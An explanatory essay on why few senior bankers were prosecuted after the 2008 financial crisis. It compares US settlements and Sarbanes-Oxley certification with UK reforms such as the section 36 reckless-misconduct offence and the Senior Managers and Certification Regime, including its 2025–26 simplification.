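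Robins was probably right about most of the decisions that caused the crisis. Making a bad loan in good faith is legal, however large the loan. In the Irish deposits case and in Serageldin's, the crime was hiding the bank's condition after things had gone wrong. The directors of the City of Glasgow Bank went to prison for much the same thing in 1879. Icelandic prosecutors could go further because they had the offence of fraud by abuse of position. They used it against Glitnir staff who had put the bank's money at risk, but those staff had also exceeded their authority and broken internal rules, not just misjudged a risk.

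At least one case deserved a closer look at whether American executives had lied about their bank's condition. On 10 September 2008 the finance chief of Lehman Brothers, Ian Lowitt, told investors that the bank had $42 billion in cash or assets it could quickly turn into cash. Lehman filed for bankruptcy five days later. The law firm that investigated the collapse found that about $15 billion of the total was hard to use, mostly because Lehman had already pledged it to other banks. At least two executives had objected to how the bank was presenting the figure.

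Lowitt told the law firm that he had not fully understood the problem, which may be true. But three Lehman executives and a Federal Reserve official, all of whom had worked on keeping the bank supplied with cash, told Eisinger that no federal investigator had ever interviewed them. The prosecutors' office responsible said it had assigned several people and ample resources to the case.

### Could prosecutors prove intent?

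Fraud requires intent, and the Justice Department argued that this was hard to prove against top managers. The people who packaged the mortgages worked several levels below them, and the people who made the loans often worked for other companies. Committees and delegation had protected senior bankers from British regulators in much the same way, even though regulators need less proof.

Rakoff thought the department was exaggerating the difficulty. American juries can infer knowledge from wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding clear evidence of an important fact. Reports of suspected mortgage fraud were rising rapidly, and banks themselves had filed most of them, so a top banker had reason to ask why his bank's mortgage securities still got the highest credit ratings. A jury might conclude that a banker who never asked was deliberately avoiding the answer.

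Lanny Breuer, the head of the department's criminal division, had also said that prosecutors needed to show that buyers relied on the false statements. Many of the buyers were sophisticated investors who might not have believed them. Rakoff answered that Breuer's claim "totally misstates the law", because a criminal fraud case never requires proof of reliance.

Rakoff had good support for his view of the law, but proving wilful blindness still requires evidence of a particular executive's state of mind. A jury needs to see what information he received and how he reacted. The Bear Stearns prosecutors had the managers' emails and still lost, although Rakoff reported that jurors said afterwards they had not necessarily thought the men innocent. Legal advice makes prosecution harder still, because an executive who told the bank's lawyers everything about a deal and followed their advice has a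 good defence to a charge of dishonesty. That argument was central to the Barclays trials. It would have been less useful at Lehman, where the bank's outside lawyer did not know that so much of the cash was hard to access.

The difficulty of proving intent explains the acquittals fairly well, but it explains less about why prosecutors brought so few cases, since they could not know how strong the evidence was until they had looked for it.

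### Settlements with companies

Rakoff considered prosecutors' focus on companies instead of individuals "arguably the most important" of his explanations. In a traditional fraud case, prosecutors start with a junior employee who told a provable lie, offer a lighter sentence in return for help, and work upwards over months or years. When the target is the company, its lawyers offer to cooperate and hire a respected law firm to investigate. About six months later, the lawyers return with a report that admits mistakes. The company pays a fine and promises to improve its controls, and prosecutors agree not to take the company to trial. By then nobody has built a case against the people responsible, who avoid prison and usually keep their money.

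The Justice Department made 242 such deals between 2004 and 2012, compared with 26 in the previous 12 years. After the crisis, 49 financial institutions paid nearly $190 billion in fines and settlements, according to *How Wall Street's Bankers Stayed Out of Jail*, and their shareholders bore the cost.

Eisinger traced the change to a series of embarrassing defeats. In 2002 prosecutors convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen over its work for Enron. The firm closed, tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. Prosecutors then charged 17 executives of another accounting firm, KPMG, with selling illegal tax shelters. A judge threw out the cases against 13 of them because the government had pressed KPMG to stop paying their legal fees. The Justice Department later barred its prosecutors from applying such pressure, so companies could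 keep funding the best available defence. Eisinger argued that prosecutors who mostly negotiated settlements also lost the skills to win trials.

The department disputed this account. Breuer said it had brought cases where there were cases to bring. Some prosecutors added that a settlement with billions in payments and years of supervision can be harsher than an indictment. That may well be true for the company, but such a settlement does not punish an executive who has already left with his bonuses.

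Settlements are probably not the whole explanation, because UK prosecutors had no formal system for them until 2014 and convicted hardly any senior bankers either.

### Staff, careers and fear of another crisis

Before 2001, the FBI had more than 1,000 agents working on financial fraud. It moved many of them to counter-terrorism after the September 11 attacks, and by about 2007 only 120 were reviewing more than 50,000 reports of mortgage fraud, or over 400 reports per agent. Iceland, with about 330,000 people, gave its special prosecutor a staff of about 100. Congress planned to provide hundreds of millions of dollars for financial fraud cases but delivered $65 million in 2010 and 2011.

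Prosecutors also had easier cases to bring. The federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan, which had the most experience of Wall Street fraud, had wiretaps from a large insider-trading investigation. It built a record of 80 wins and no losses in insider-trading cases. Rakoff, who once led the office's securities fraud unit, guessed that a prosecutor with both an insider-trading case and a financial-crisis case would naturally spend her time on the insider-trading case, which was almost ready for trial. Several former members of the office told Eisinger that prosecuting bankers had never been a real priority.

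Rakoff and Eisinger disagreed about how ambition affected prosecutors. Rakoff dismissed the theory that they went easy on banks because they hoped to work for them later. He argued that convicting a famous executive is the best way for a prosecutor to make a name. Eisinger's sources described lawyers under Breuer who were afraid that a defeat would spoil their records. The insider-trading cases fit both accounts, because they offered well-known defendants and a high chance of winning. Eisinger told Knowledge at Wharton that he had also found an email in which an SEC official described Goldman Sachs bankers as "good people who have made one bad mistake". A single email is weak evidence of a general attitude, though others may have thought the same.

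Officials' fear that prosecuting banks would damage the economy is well documented. The Attorney General, Eric Holder, told Congress that some institutions were difficult to prosecute because charges might harm the national or even the world economy. He later said people had misunderstood him. In 2012, before the Justice Department settled with HSBC over its dealings with drug cartels and countries under sanctions, Breuer asked regulators whether the financial system could cope with an indictment. A Treasury official warned it might cause wider problems. HSBC paid almost $2 billion, and nobody went to prison.

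As Rakoff pointed out, the fear that prosecuting a big bank would make it collapse was never a reason to spare individuals. Nobody had argued that a bank would collapse because one of its executives faced trial. The fear may have been exaggerated even for banks, since TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to failings in its anti-money-laundering controls and stayed in business. It probably mattered indirectly, by making prosecutors more likely to accept settlements that did not require them to investigate particular individuals.

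Finally, Rakoff suggested that the government had helped create the crisis. It had encouraged loans to people on low incomes and relaxed its supervision, and during the crisis it pushed healthy banks to buy failing ones. An executive could plausibly tell a jury that he had only done what officials wanted. McAteer's sentence in Ireland is a good example of how well this argument can work.

The evidence most strongly supports the explanation that authorities did not investigate enough. Iceland had a dedicated office, seized documents early and convicted top executives. It also had more useful laws, and some of the conduct there was very blatant, so the same effort in New York or London would probably have produced fewer convictions. But American prosecutors investigated so little that nobody can say how many there would have been.

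### New instructions for American prosecutors

In September 2015 the Deputy Attorney General, Sally Yates, tried to end the practice of settling with companies without pursuing the individuals responsible. Under her memo, a company could get credit for cooperating only if it handed over all the relevant facts about every individual involved in the misconduct. Prosecutors had to focus on individuals from the start and could not normally promise them protection in a deal with the company. Before settling, prosecutors also needed a plan to resolve the individuals' cases within the limitation period, and they had to explain in writing any decision not to charge them.

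The Justice Department's 2015 Yates memo came too late for most of the conduct behind the crisis, because many of the relevant offences had a five-year time limit. It also left companies' own lawyers in charge of much of the fact-finding. The memo gave those lawyers a reason to name people, but the easiest people to name are usually those who sent the incriminating emails, not their bosses.

In 2018 Rod Rosenstein narrowed the rule to people who were substantially involved in or responsible for the misconduct, after complaints that companies were wasting time on marginal figures. Lisa Monaco restored the wider version in 2021. In May 2025 the head of the criminal division, Matthew Galeotti, described prosecuting individuals as the department's first priority, while giving companies that report their own crimes a clearer way to avoid charges. These were internal instructions, so courts cannot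 make prosecutors follow them and later officials can rewrite them.

### When a manager's crime counts as the company's

The UK changed its law on corporate guilt. English courts had traditionally convicted a company of a crime such as fraud only if the guilty person was its "directing mind and will", which usually meant someone at the very top with full authority over the matter. That person is easy to identify in a small firm, but a bank with many committees may have nobody who qualifies. The charges against Barclays failed because the board had kept the final say over the deals with Qatar, so even the chief executive's alleged dishonesty did not count as the bank's.

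Since December 2023, section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has made a company guilty of an economic crime if one of its senior managers commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. "Senior manager" is defined more broadly here than in the SMCR, covering anyone who plays a significant role in managing a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how to manage it, whether or not a regulator approved them. In 2025 the government proposed extending the rule to all crimes. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes the English test without limiting it to economic crimes.

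The same Act created an offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025. A large organisation is liable if an employee or other associate commits a fraud meant to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors do not need to show that a senior manager was guilty.

Both changes make it easier to punish the company, but neither creates a new way to punish an executive. Under section 196, prosecutors still have to prove that a senior manager committed the underlying crime, which they failed to do at the Barclays trials. American courts have long held companies responsible for crimes that ordinary employees commit in the course of their work and for the company's benefit. Prosecutors there used the great power this gave them to extract settlements from companies, but they convicted very few of the people in charge.

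### The crime of causing a bank to fail

Parliament also made one kind of terrible management a crime. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had recommended an offence of reckless misconduct in running a bank, and section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 created a version of it. It has applied since March 2016 and carries up to seven years in prison. Only senior managers in the SMCR sense can commit it, and only at banks, building societies and the largest investment firms. The prosecution must prove all of the following:

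- The senior manager took a decision about how to run the business, agreed to it, or failed to take steps that he or she could have taken to prevent it.
- At the time, the manager was aware of a risk that carrying out the decision might cause the institution to fail.
- The manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position.
- Carrying out the decision did cause the failure.

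The wording about agreeing to a decision or failing to prevent it is meant to deal with decisions made by committees. A director who said nothing while colleagues approved a ruinous takeover could be guilty along with the person who proposed it. Prosecutors do not have to prove dishonesty, so the offence covers conduct that fraud law does not.

The other requirements are much harder to meet. A manager who never understood the danger is not guilty, which gives managers another reason not to ask about risks. Most bank bosses are aware of some risk of failure, so a trial would probably depend on whether their behaviour fell far below the expected standard. If other banks were making similar bets, the defence would cite them. The prosecution must also tie the bank's failure to a particular decision, which is difficult because a bank may make bad loans for five years and then fail in a week when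 lenders panic. Given these difficulties, Black and Kershaw's doubts about a recklessness offence seem justified.

Nobody appears to have faced a charge under section 36. There have been few cases to bring, because the section does not apply to decisions taken before March 2016 and few British banks have failed since. The UK arm of Silicon Valley Bank, which the Bank of England sold to HSBC for £1 in March 2023, probably met the legal definition of failure. But its trouble came mainly from its American parent, so prosecutors would have struggled to blame a decision by one of its British managers.

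## Sarbanes-Oxley: making executives sign for the accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom and more than a decade before section 36 became law. Congress tried to make ignorance a weaker excuse for executives whose company's accounts were false. The act requires the chief executive and finance chief of every company that files regular reports with the SEC, including many banks, to sign a personal statement about each quarterly and annual report.

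### What the executives sign

The Act contains two certifications. The first, in section 302, is a matter of civil law. According to the U.S. Code, each officer must certify that:

1. The officer has reviewed the report.
2. As far as the officer knows, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and does not mislead by leaving one out. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor.
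3. As far as the officer knows, the accounts fairly present the company's financial condition and results in all material respects.
4. The signing officers are responsible for the company's internal controls. They have designed these controls so that material information reaches them, tested them within the 90 days before the report, and published their conclusions.
5. They have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness in the controls. They have also disclosed any fraud, however small, by managers or by other staff with a significant role in the controls.
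6. The report states whether the controls changed significantly after the test.

The second and third clauses cover only what the officer knows, so on their own they would give executives a reason not to ask questions. The fourth makes the executive responsible for a system that informs them of problems. This was the bigger change, because officers who signed a company's reports were already liable for misleading statements in them, as the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) acknowledged. The SEC also fixed the wording of the certificate, so no company can soften it.

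Section 302 sets no penalty of its own. The SEC can sue over a false certificate and seek a fine or a ban from running public companies, and section 304 separately lets it recover some pay. Two former executives argued that the SEC could sue only over missing certificates, but a federal appeals court disagreed (McLaughlin and Cohn, 2016). Lawyers differ on how much fault the SEC must prove. *Unflexed Muscle*, a 2025 CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the law professor Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg, says negligence is enough. The corporate lawyer Robert Zito thought the section implied strict liability (Zito, 2007, *SOX 302 Certifications*).

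Section 906 adds a shorter certificate under criminal law. The officer certifies that the report "fully complies" with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects. Under the U.S. Code, an officer who signs knowing that the report falls short faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer signs "willfully", the maximum is 20 years and $5 million. The section does not define the difference, but in U.S. criminal law "willfully" usually means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Even before 2002, knowingly and willfully filing a false report carried up to 10 years and $1 million, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2004) noted.

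The words "fully complies" make no exception for trivial errors. Read literally, they could make an executive who knew about a small technical defect criminally liable, although Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) doubted that courts would accept this reading.

Both levels of the offence require knowledge, so careless signing is not a crime under section 906. In March 2004 the SEC sued Cedric Kushner Promotions, alleging that its chief executive had signed the annual report and the certificate without reading either (*SEC Brings Another Certification Enforcement*, 2004). That would be clear negligence, but to convict him under section 906, a prosecutor would have had to prove that he knew the report was false or had deliberately avoided finding out.

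### What happens inside the company

The heads of large companies cannot check the accounts personally, so most ask the managers below them to sign similar statements about their own areas. The Act does not require this practice, called sub-certification, but it spread quickly. In a 2003 survey of 555 finance officials, over two-thirds had to certify the information they supplied (IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information*, 2003). In a survey of 102 companies in late 2025, 92% used sub-certification and a quarter collected signatures from more than 50 people (EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption*, 2026).

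The SEC also recommended that companies set up a disclosure committee, a group of senior staff who decide what investors need to know. An early survey of about 300 public companies found that 74% of large companies had one but only 33% of small ones did (*Disclosure committees becoming widespread*). In a later survey for EY's *Harnessing disclosure committees for modern reporting* (2024), 96% of companies had one.

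Suppose a regional finance manager at a hospital chain knows that insurers are disputing $20 million of bills. She might assume that head office already knows. If she has to list disputed income on a form and sign it, she must either report the dispute or sign a false statement. If she reports it and the finance chief leaves it out of the accounts, her form is evidence that he had the information.

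That evidence can matter more in court than the chief's own signature. Investors who sue for fraud must show that an executive knew the accounts were wrong or was severely reckless. In 2006 a federal appeals court held in a case against NDC Health that a false certificate does not prove this by itself. It counts only if the signer had reason to suspect a problem, such as "glaring accounting irregularities". Otherwise, the court reasoned, every accounting mistake would look like fraud. A second appeals court agreed in 2007.

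Sub-certification works less well when it becomes routine. In the 2025 survey, 68% of companies sent everyone the same form, and 85% asked signers to confirm that they had followed the internal controls. Only 49% asked about undisclosed problems with suppliers, customers or partners, although people are less likely to answer a specific question with an automatic yes. At 44% of companies, the process ran separately from the disclosure committee. Many respondents said the forms had rarely or never revealed a concern, though one said they sometimes led to useful conversations and changes to draft reports.

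The forms may even discourage people from speaking up. In an experiment reported in *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015) asked participants to consider whether to report a superior's fraud. When the superior had signed a form denying any fraud, participants felt less personally responsible and were less inclined to report it. The study measured intentions, so the effect in a real company could be smaller or larger.

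Sub-certifications also do little when the people signing them are running the scheme. The SEC accused senior executives of Tenet Healthcare of hiding that its growth depended on exploiting a loophole in payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Tenet's gross revenue had risen by 118% while its costs rose by 16.5%. When its reliance on the loophole became public, its shares lost about half their value, or $11.3 billion. Every executive the SEC sued had signed sub-certifications. Tenet paid a $10 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. Zito concluded that the sub-certifications had "failed miserably" at Tenet, and he doubted that a chief executive could escape liability just by relying on those signed by subordinates.

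### The trial of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, founder of the Alabama healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the Act. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. At least 15 people pleaded guilty to charges related to the fraud, including all five of the company's former finance chiefs (American Medical News, 2005). Two former executives, William Owens and Weston Smith, admitted violating the certification rules.

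Prosecutors first charged Scrushy with 85 counts. Of the 36 that went to the jury, only one concerned false certification. The five finance chiefs testified that Scrushy was involved in the fraud, and jurors heard secret recordings of him. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had run the scheme to get rich and then blamed him to save themselves. On 28 June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all counts.

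Some lawyers blamed the trial's location in Birmingham, where Scrushy was a well-known philanthropist. In the Los Angeles Times article *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005), the law professor John Coffee said that jurors with business experience in a neutral city would have convicted Scrushy fairly quickly. The jury also had to work through a 37-page verdict form, according to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*.

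Like the fraud charges, the certification charge depended on whether Scrushy knew the accounts were false. Once jurors doubted that, they could not convict him on his signature alone. The prosecutor told CNN Money (2005) that the verdict did not reflect on the Act itself, and she was largely right. But it showed that a certificate cannot replace evidence of knowledge. Earlier that year, another jury had convicted Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom, who also said he had known nothing, although he faced no certification charge. In both trials, the certification rule mattered less than whether jurors believed the subordinates.

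Scrushy did worse in civil cases, where the standard of proof is lower. He settled with the SEC for $81 million in 2007, and two years later a court found that he owed HealthSouth $2.88 billion. His lawyers said he did not have the money (JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion*, 2009).

### How often the authorities enforce certification

Madigan reported in *SOX* that, four years after the Act passed, only a handful of cases under it had reached court. Zito reviewed the SEC's first five years of certification cases and found that all of them involved fraud or serious accounting irregularities. He described the certification charges as "piled on" to cases that the SEC would have brought anyway.

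The pattern has hardly changed since. From 2020 to 2024, the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions accusing chief executives or finance chiefs of violating the certification rule. It brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years alone. Apparently, it has brought only one case for knowing misconduct based on certification alone, and none for negligence. It has, however, settled many negligent certification claims as part of wider cases. The executives involved usually ran small companies. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in the full version of *Unflexed Muscle*, describe enforcement against the heads of S&P 500 companies as "nearly nonexistent".

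The SEC still had bad accounts to investigate, so greater care by executives may not explain the low number of certification cases. It brought roughly 50 accounting and auditing actions a year between 2017 and 2024, judging by figures in Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*. In 2025 it brought only 10, so certification cases are unlikely to have become more common.

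The Steinbergs call this a deliberate policy choice, but there is also a practical reason for it. When the SEC can prove fraud, a certification charge adds little, and when it can't, a negligence case against a well-defended executive may not seem worth the cost. Section 302 could add most to older fraud law in negligence cases, but the SEC almost never brings them, so a careless executive at a large company has little reason to fear the consequences of signing.

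### Did certification change anything?

In June 2002, a month before the Act, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. Of the 695 companies with a deadline of 14 August, 631 met it, according to a letter to the SEC from an accounting researcher at UC Davis (2003). Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that certification did not affect how investors valued companies. Haslem's explanation was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad" (Yeager, 2007, *FSU researcher*).

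This is decent evidence that investors learned little from the signatures. It is much weaker evidence on whether the accounts became more accurate, since executives might have checked their figures more carefully without surprising investors.

That is hard to measure because companies all began certifying at about the same time, which left no similar group of non-certifying companies for comparison. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors, restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to their clients, and made companies report on their internal controls under section 404. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed the same year. If accounts improved after 2002, any of these could be the reason. Romano (2005), in *Quack Corporate Governance*, argued that the available research did not support several of the Act's main requirements, including certification.

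*Certification Effect of New Legislation*, by Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, did find a comparison group, but for a different part of the Act, section 404, from which some companies had a temporary and largely arbitrary exemption. After the Act, exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace their chief executives when they had to correct past accounts, while companies that had to comply in full became less likely to do so. The paper suggests that meeting the stricter rules made a company look well run, which eased the pressure to act after misconduct. Executives in both groups had to sign certificates, so the result does not measure the effect of signing, but it does suggest that formal compliance can protect a chief executive.

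Certification is less likely to reduce risk-taking. Executives certify only how the accounts report their decisions, so a chief executive who risks the bank's survival on mortgages can sign truthfully if the accounts report the loans properly. The heads of America's listed banks had been signing for six years when Lehman failed. The rule also covers only quarterly and annual reports, so Lehman's finance chief did not have to certify the cash figure he gave investors just before the bankruptcy.

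### Why accounts suit a signature

Certification works best when people agree on how to check the signed statement. Suppose a company counts a $10 million sale in December, but the goods leave the warehouse in January. If the accounting rules count a sale only on delivery, shipping records can prove that the accounts are wrong. The company may then have to publish a correction, and the only remaining question is what the signer knew.

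Other parts of the certificate are less precise. Two competent auditors can disagree about whether a company's controls are effective, so an executive can defend a poor assessment as an honest opinion. The SEC said that a "fair presentation" requires more than following accounting rules. This stops executives from using technical compliance as a defense, but it also makes it harder to prove that a certificate is false. The legal scholar Lawrence Cunningham told Congress that officers' certificates should carry more regulatory weight than "audit boilerplate", and that regulators should rely more on professional judgment than on checklists (Cunningham, 2025). That could make signing less routine, but the more a certificate depends on judgment, the harder it is to show that the signer was wrong. Certifying that a bank's lending was prudent or that an AI model was safe would raise the same problem,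 because experts disagree about what would prove either.

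## How the UK regime assigns responsibilities to named managers

The SMCR covers almost everything a financial firm does, while a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate covers a company's accounts. The regime requires the firm to record in advance which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business, rather than asking executives to vouch for a result. When something goes wrong, the regulator can start with the named manager instead of working up through committees, as the FSA's investigators had to.

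The regime began in March 2016 with banks, building societies, credit unions and the largest investment firms. It reached insurers in December 2018 and most other financial firms a year later. That last step added roughly 47,000 firms, from fund managers to small mortgage brokers. The regime also covers UK branches of foreign firms. It does not cover stock exchanges or clearing houses, although a 2023 law would allow it to.

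Small firms have fewer senior roles to fill and do not need a responsibilities map. The FCA classes the largest and most complex of the firms that it alone regulates as "enhanced", and their rules are close to those for banks. Under the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), several of the size thresholds for enhanced firms rose by 30% in July 2026 to account for inflation. The assets under management threshold for fund managers rose from £50 billion to £65 billion, according to Linklaters' *UK streamlines senior manager accountability processes* (2026).

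### How a manager gets a responsibility

The regulators publish a list of senior roles, and each firm must work out who holds them. At a bank, these roles include the chief executive, the finance chief, the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit, and the chairs of the board and its main committees. The list also covers the head of a very large division. One of the tests in guidance from the PRA (2026) is whether the division brings in more than 20% of the firm's gross revenue.

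A firm could try to keep someone off the list by giving them an unusual title. To prevent this, the regime includes a role called "other overall responsibility", which applies to the most senior person in charge of any activity that no other senior manager covers. The FCA expects this person to report directly to the board or its equivalent.

The firm then vets its candidate on much the same criteria as the FSA once used, and obtains references and a criminal record check. If satisfied, it applies to the regulator, which assesses the candidate itself. At a bank, the PRA decides on applications for the roles that matter most to the bank's soundness, with the FCA's consent, and the FCA decides on others, such as the head of compliance. By law, the regulators have three months to decide. The PRA's median decision time was 28 days in the winter of 2025–26, down from 62 a year earlier, according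 to its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026).

The regulators also publish a list of "prescribed responsibilities", duties that a firm must give to one of its senior managers. Examples are preventing financial crime, managing the bank's capital and keeping the responsibilities map accurate. The holder should normally be the most senior person who manages the area, so a bank can't assign financial crime to a junior colleague just to have someone to blame.

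Each candidate's application to the regulator includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out everything that person will answer for. The firm combines this information in a responsibilities map, which also shows reporting lines and committees. Any gap between two managers' responsibilities should be visible on the map.

Consider a hypothetical bank with 1,500 staff that takes deposits and makes mortgage loans. An outside supplier runs the software behind its customers' accounts. The bank divides risk, technology and outsourcing among three executives:

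| Manager | Role | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Amara | Chief risk officer | Proposes limits on the bank's risks, including how long payments can be down, and checks that other departments respect them |
| Ben | Head of operations and technology | Runs the bank's own systems, protects them from attack and tests the backups |
| Clare | Other overall responsibility, for outsourcing | Chooses suppliers, negotiates their contracts and monitors their work |

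The compliance team compares the three statements with a list of everything the bank has to do and finds a gap. If the software supplier went bankrupt, the bank would need to move its accounts to another supplier quickly, and nobody is responsible for making sure it could. Ben assumed this was a matter for the contract, and Clare assumed it was a technical problem. The bank gives the job to Ben, rewrites his statement and updates the map.

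A year later the supplier fails, and customers cannot reach their money for five days because the bank never rehearsed the move. Ben cannot say that he thought it was Clare's job, because the documents show it was his. Whether he did it well enough depends on the legal test of reasonable steps. He may still have a good defence, for example that he asked for money to run a rehearsal and the board refused.

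Amara's position is less clear. She did not manage the supplier or the systems, but she was supposed to notice that the bank could not stay within its own limit on outages. Any division between people who run a business and people who check it creates this kind of overlap. An overlap is less of a problem than a gap, since a regulator can hold two people to account for different parts of the same failure.

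### Staff below the top

Many employees who are not senior managers could still do serious harm, including mortgage advisers, traders and their supervisors. Their employer, rather than the regulators, must assess and certify every year that each one is fit and proper for the job. The FCA counts about 139,000 of these employees, performing about 261,000 certified functions, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026).

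The conduct rules cover nearly all employees, not just senior managers. The exceptions are staff such as cleaners and caterers, whose jobs have nothing to do with finance. Employees must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. They must also be open with regulators, treat customers fairly, follow proper standards in the markets and try to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Four more rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their area, take reasonable steps to make it comply with regulation, delegate only to suitable people and supervise them, and tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know.

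These rules let the FCA act against a trader or a rate submitter even if that person's job did not require approval, which closes a gap that the LIBOR scandal exposed. Firms must train staff in the rules and tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking them.

References are meant to stop people from escaping a bad record by changing jobs. Before a firm appoints a senior manager or certifies someone, it must ask the person's employers from the past six years about misconduct and other facts relevant to the person's fitness. A former employer that later discovers misconduct must correct its reference. In April 2026 the FCA shortened the time in which it expects firms to provide a reference from six weeks to four.

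### Where allocation breaks down

When two people hold one senior role, because they share the job or because one is handing over to the other, the regulators generally treat each of them as responsible for all of it. Otherwise, both could avoid individual blame by saying that responsibility was shared, as members of a committee could (the "Murder on the Orient Express defence").

Dividing a responsibility between managers can leave nobody monitoring activity that spans the parts, even if the split looks sensible on an organisation chart. Suppose a bank gives one manager the financial crime controls for personal accounts and another the controls for business accounts. A criminal who moves money between the two types of account may look harmless to both managers. The FCA's new guidance describes when a firm may split a responsibility.

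Assigning responsibility is harder when group executives are abroad. The chief executive of an American bank's London subsidiary may depend on New York for her budget, computer systems and risk limits. Barings had a similar problem with its matrix management structure. The UK regime therefore requires approval for anyone at a parent or sister company who has significant influence over how the UK firm runs its regulated business. The firm must identify these people, but the PRA can also do so and tell the firm to apply for approval. In some cases, a large owner of the firm also needs approval.

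"Significant influence" is a matter of judgement. A subsidiary may not want to tell its own bosses that they need a British regulator's approval, so it has a reason to read the phrase narrowly. When the PRA tried to clarify it, seven of the 22 organisations that commented said the new wording would mean more people needed approval. The PRA replied that it had not intended this and rewrote some of its examples. The FCA issued separate guidance that it hopes will reduce the number of people who need approval. Even approved executives may be hard to discipline, since a ban from British finance probably matters less to someone with a career in New York.

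A responsibility can also be left without a manager when someone falls ill or leaves suddenly. A firm may use a stand-in without approval if the absence is temporary or reasonably unforeseen. Until April 2026, the stand-in could serve for at most 12 weeks, including the time the regulator took to decide on any application. The firm now has 12 weeks to apply, and the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides. If the regulator takes the full three months, someone without approval could do the job for almost six months.

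The regulators reduced this risk by applying the senior managers' conduct rules to stand-ins. Several firms wanted the initial period extended to about six months, but the PRA refused because firms might start to treat unapproved cover as normal and neglect their succession plans. Stand-ins cannot take on prescribed responsibilities, so the firm has to give those to another senior manager, who may know little about the area.

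The regulators' own records may also be out of date. Firms used to send in a new statement when a manager's responsibilities changed, but since April 2026 they have had up to six months to do so and need to submit only the latest version. If our bank moved supplier failure from Ben to Clare in May and from Clare to Amara in August, the regulator might never receive the version naming Clare. Investigators could still find it in the full record that firms must keep, but relying on that record is a weakness if the firm is also under investigation. Some firms that commented on the change worried about missed deadlines and statements that no longer matched the map.

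### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The longer deadlines for stand-ins and statements were part of a wider attempt to make the SMCR cheaper. In July 2025 the government and both regulators published proposals to simplify it, and they now share a target of halving the burden on firms. The regulators made the first changes in April 2026, using powers they already had.

Some of these changes are small. A criminal record check now stays valid for six months instead of three, and an email can serve as a certificate. Firms can also include the yearly assessment in staff appraisals. Since July, firms no longer have to certify the same person more than once for overlapping functions. The FCA (2026) expects this to remove about 15% of certification roles.

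The regulators could not go much further because Parliament had written many of the details into the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025), the government singled out annual recertification and the wide range of roles covered as requirements that added cost for limited benefit. Its decisions followed in April in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). It plans to:

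- remove certification from the Act, leaving the regulators to decide what should replace it;
- let firms notify the regulators of some senior appointments instead of waiting for approval;
- repeal the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities, and the duties to train staff in the conduct rules and report breaches, so that the regulators can set their own requirements;
- shorten the deadline for decisions on senior managers from three months to two.

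These changes need an Act of Parliament, and the government put them in the Financial Services and Markets Bill, as HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reported. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes the result as a dual-track system. Managers would need approval before starting in some roles. For other roles, the firm would vet the manager and then notify the regulator, and the manager would have the same duties as an approved one. The Treasury also wants regulators to be able to require approval at particular firms.

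On 22 October 2026, the FCA and PRA proposed using the new freedom to end certification for all 139,000 people, though firms would still have to check that relevant staff were competent and suitable. According to Norman (2026), in *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul*, firms would notify the regulators of appointments to non-executive senior roles instead of seeking approval, but would still need approval for the main executives. For most staff below senior manager, firms would report breaches of the conduct rules only if they led to a final written warning or dismissal.

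The FCA estimates that this would save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what they spend complying with the regime. That implies a current cost of roughly £434 million a year. Firms would first spend £61.7 million on the transition. The FCA puts the net benefit over ten years at £1.91 billion in today's money.

### The argument over cost

Firms make a strong case against the annual certificate. Those with many certified staff told the Treasury they carry out thousands of assessments a year, which take up the time of managers, personnel departments and compliance teams. Several called the certificate a formality that added little to what they already recorded. An employer that discovers a trader is dishonest should also act immediately, whatever date is on his certificate.

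The complaints about the rules for senior managers are more mixed in merit. Firms can reasonably object to filing a new statement every time someone covers for a colleague. But some also said that individual accountability puts off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. The consultation responses do not show whether this harms the UK or means that the regime is discouraging people who do not want to answer for their decisions.

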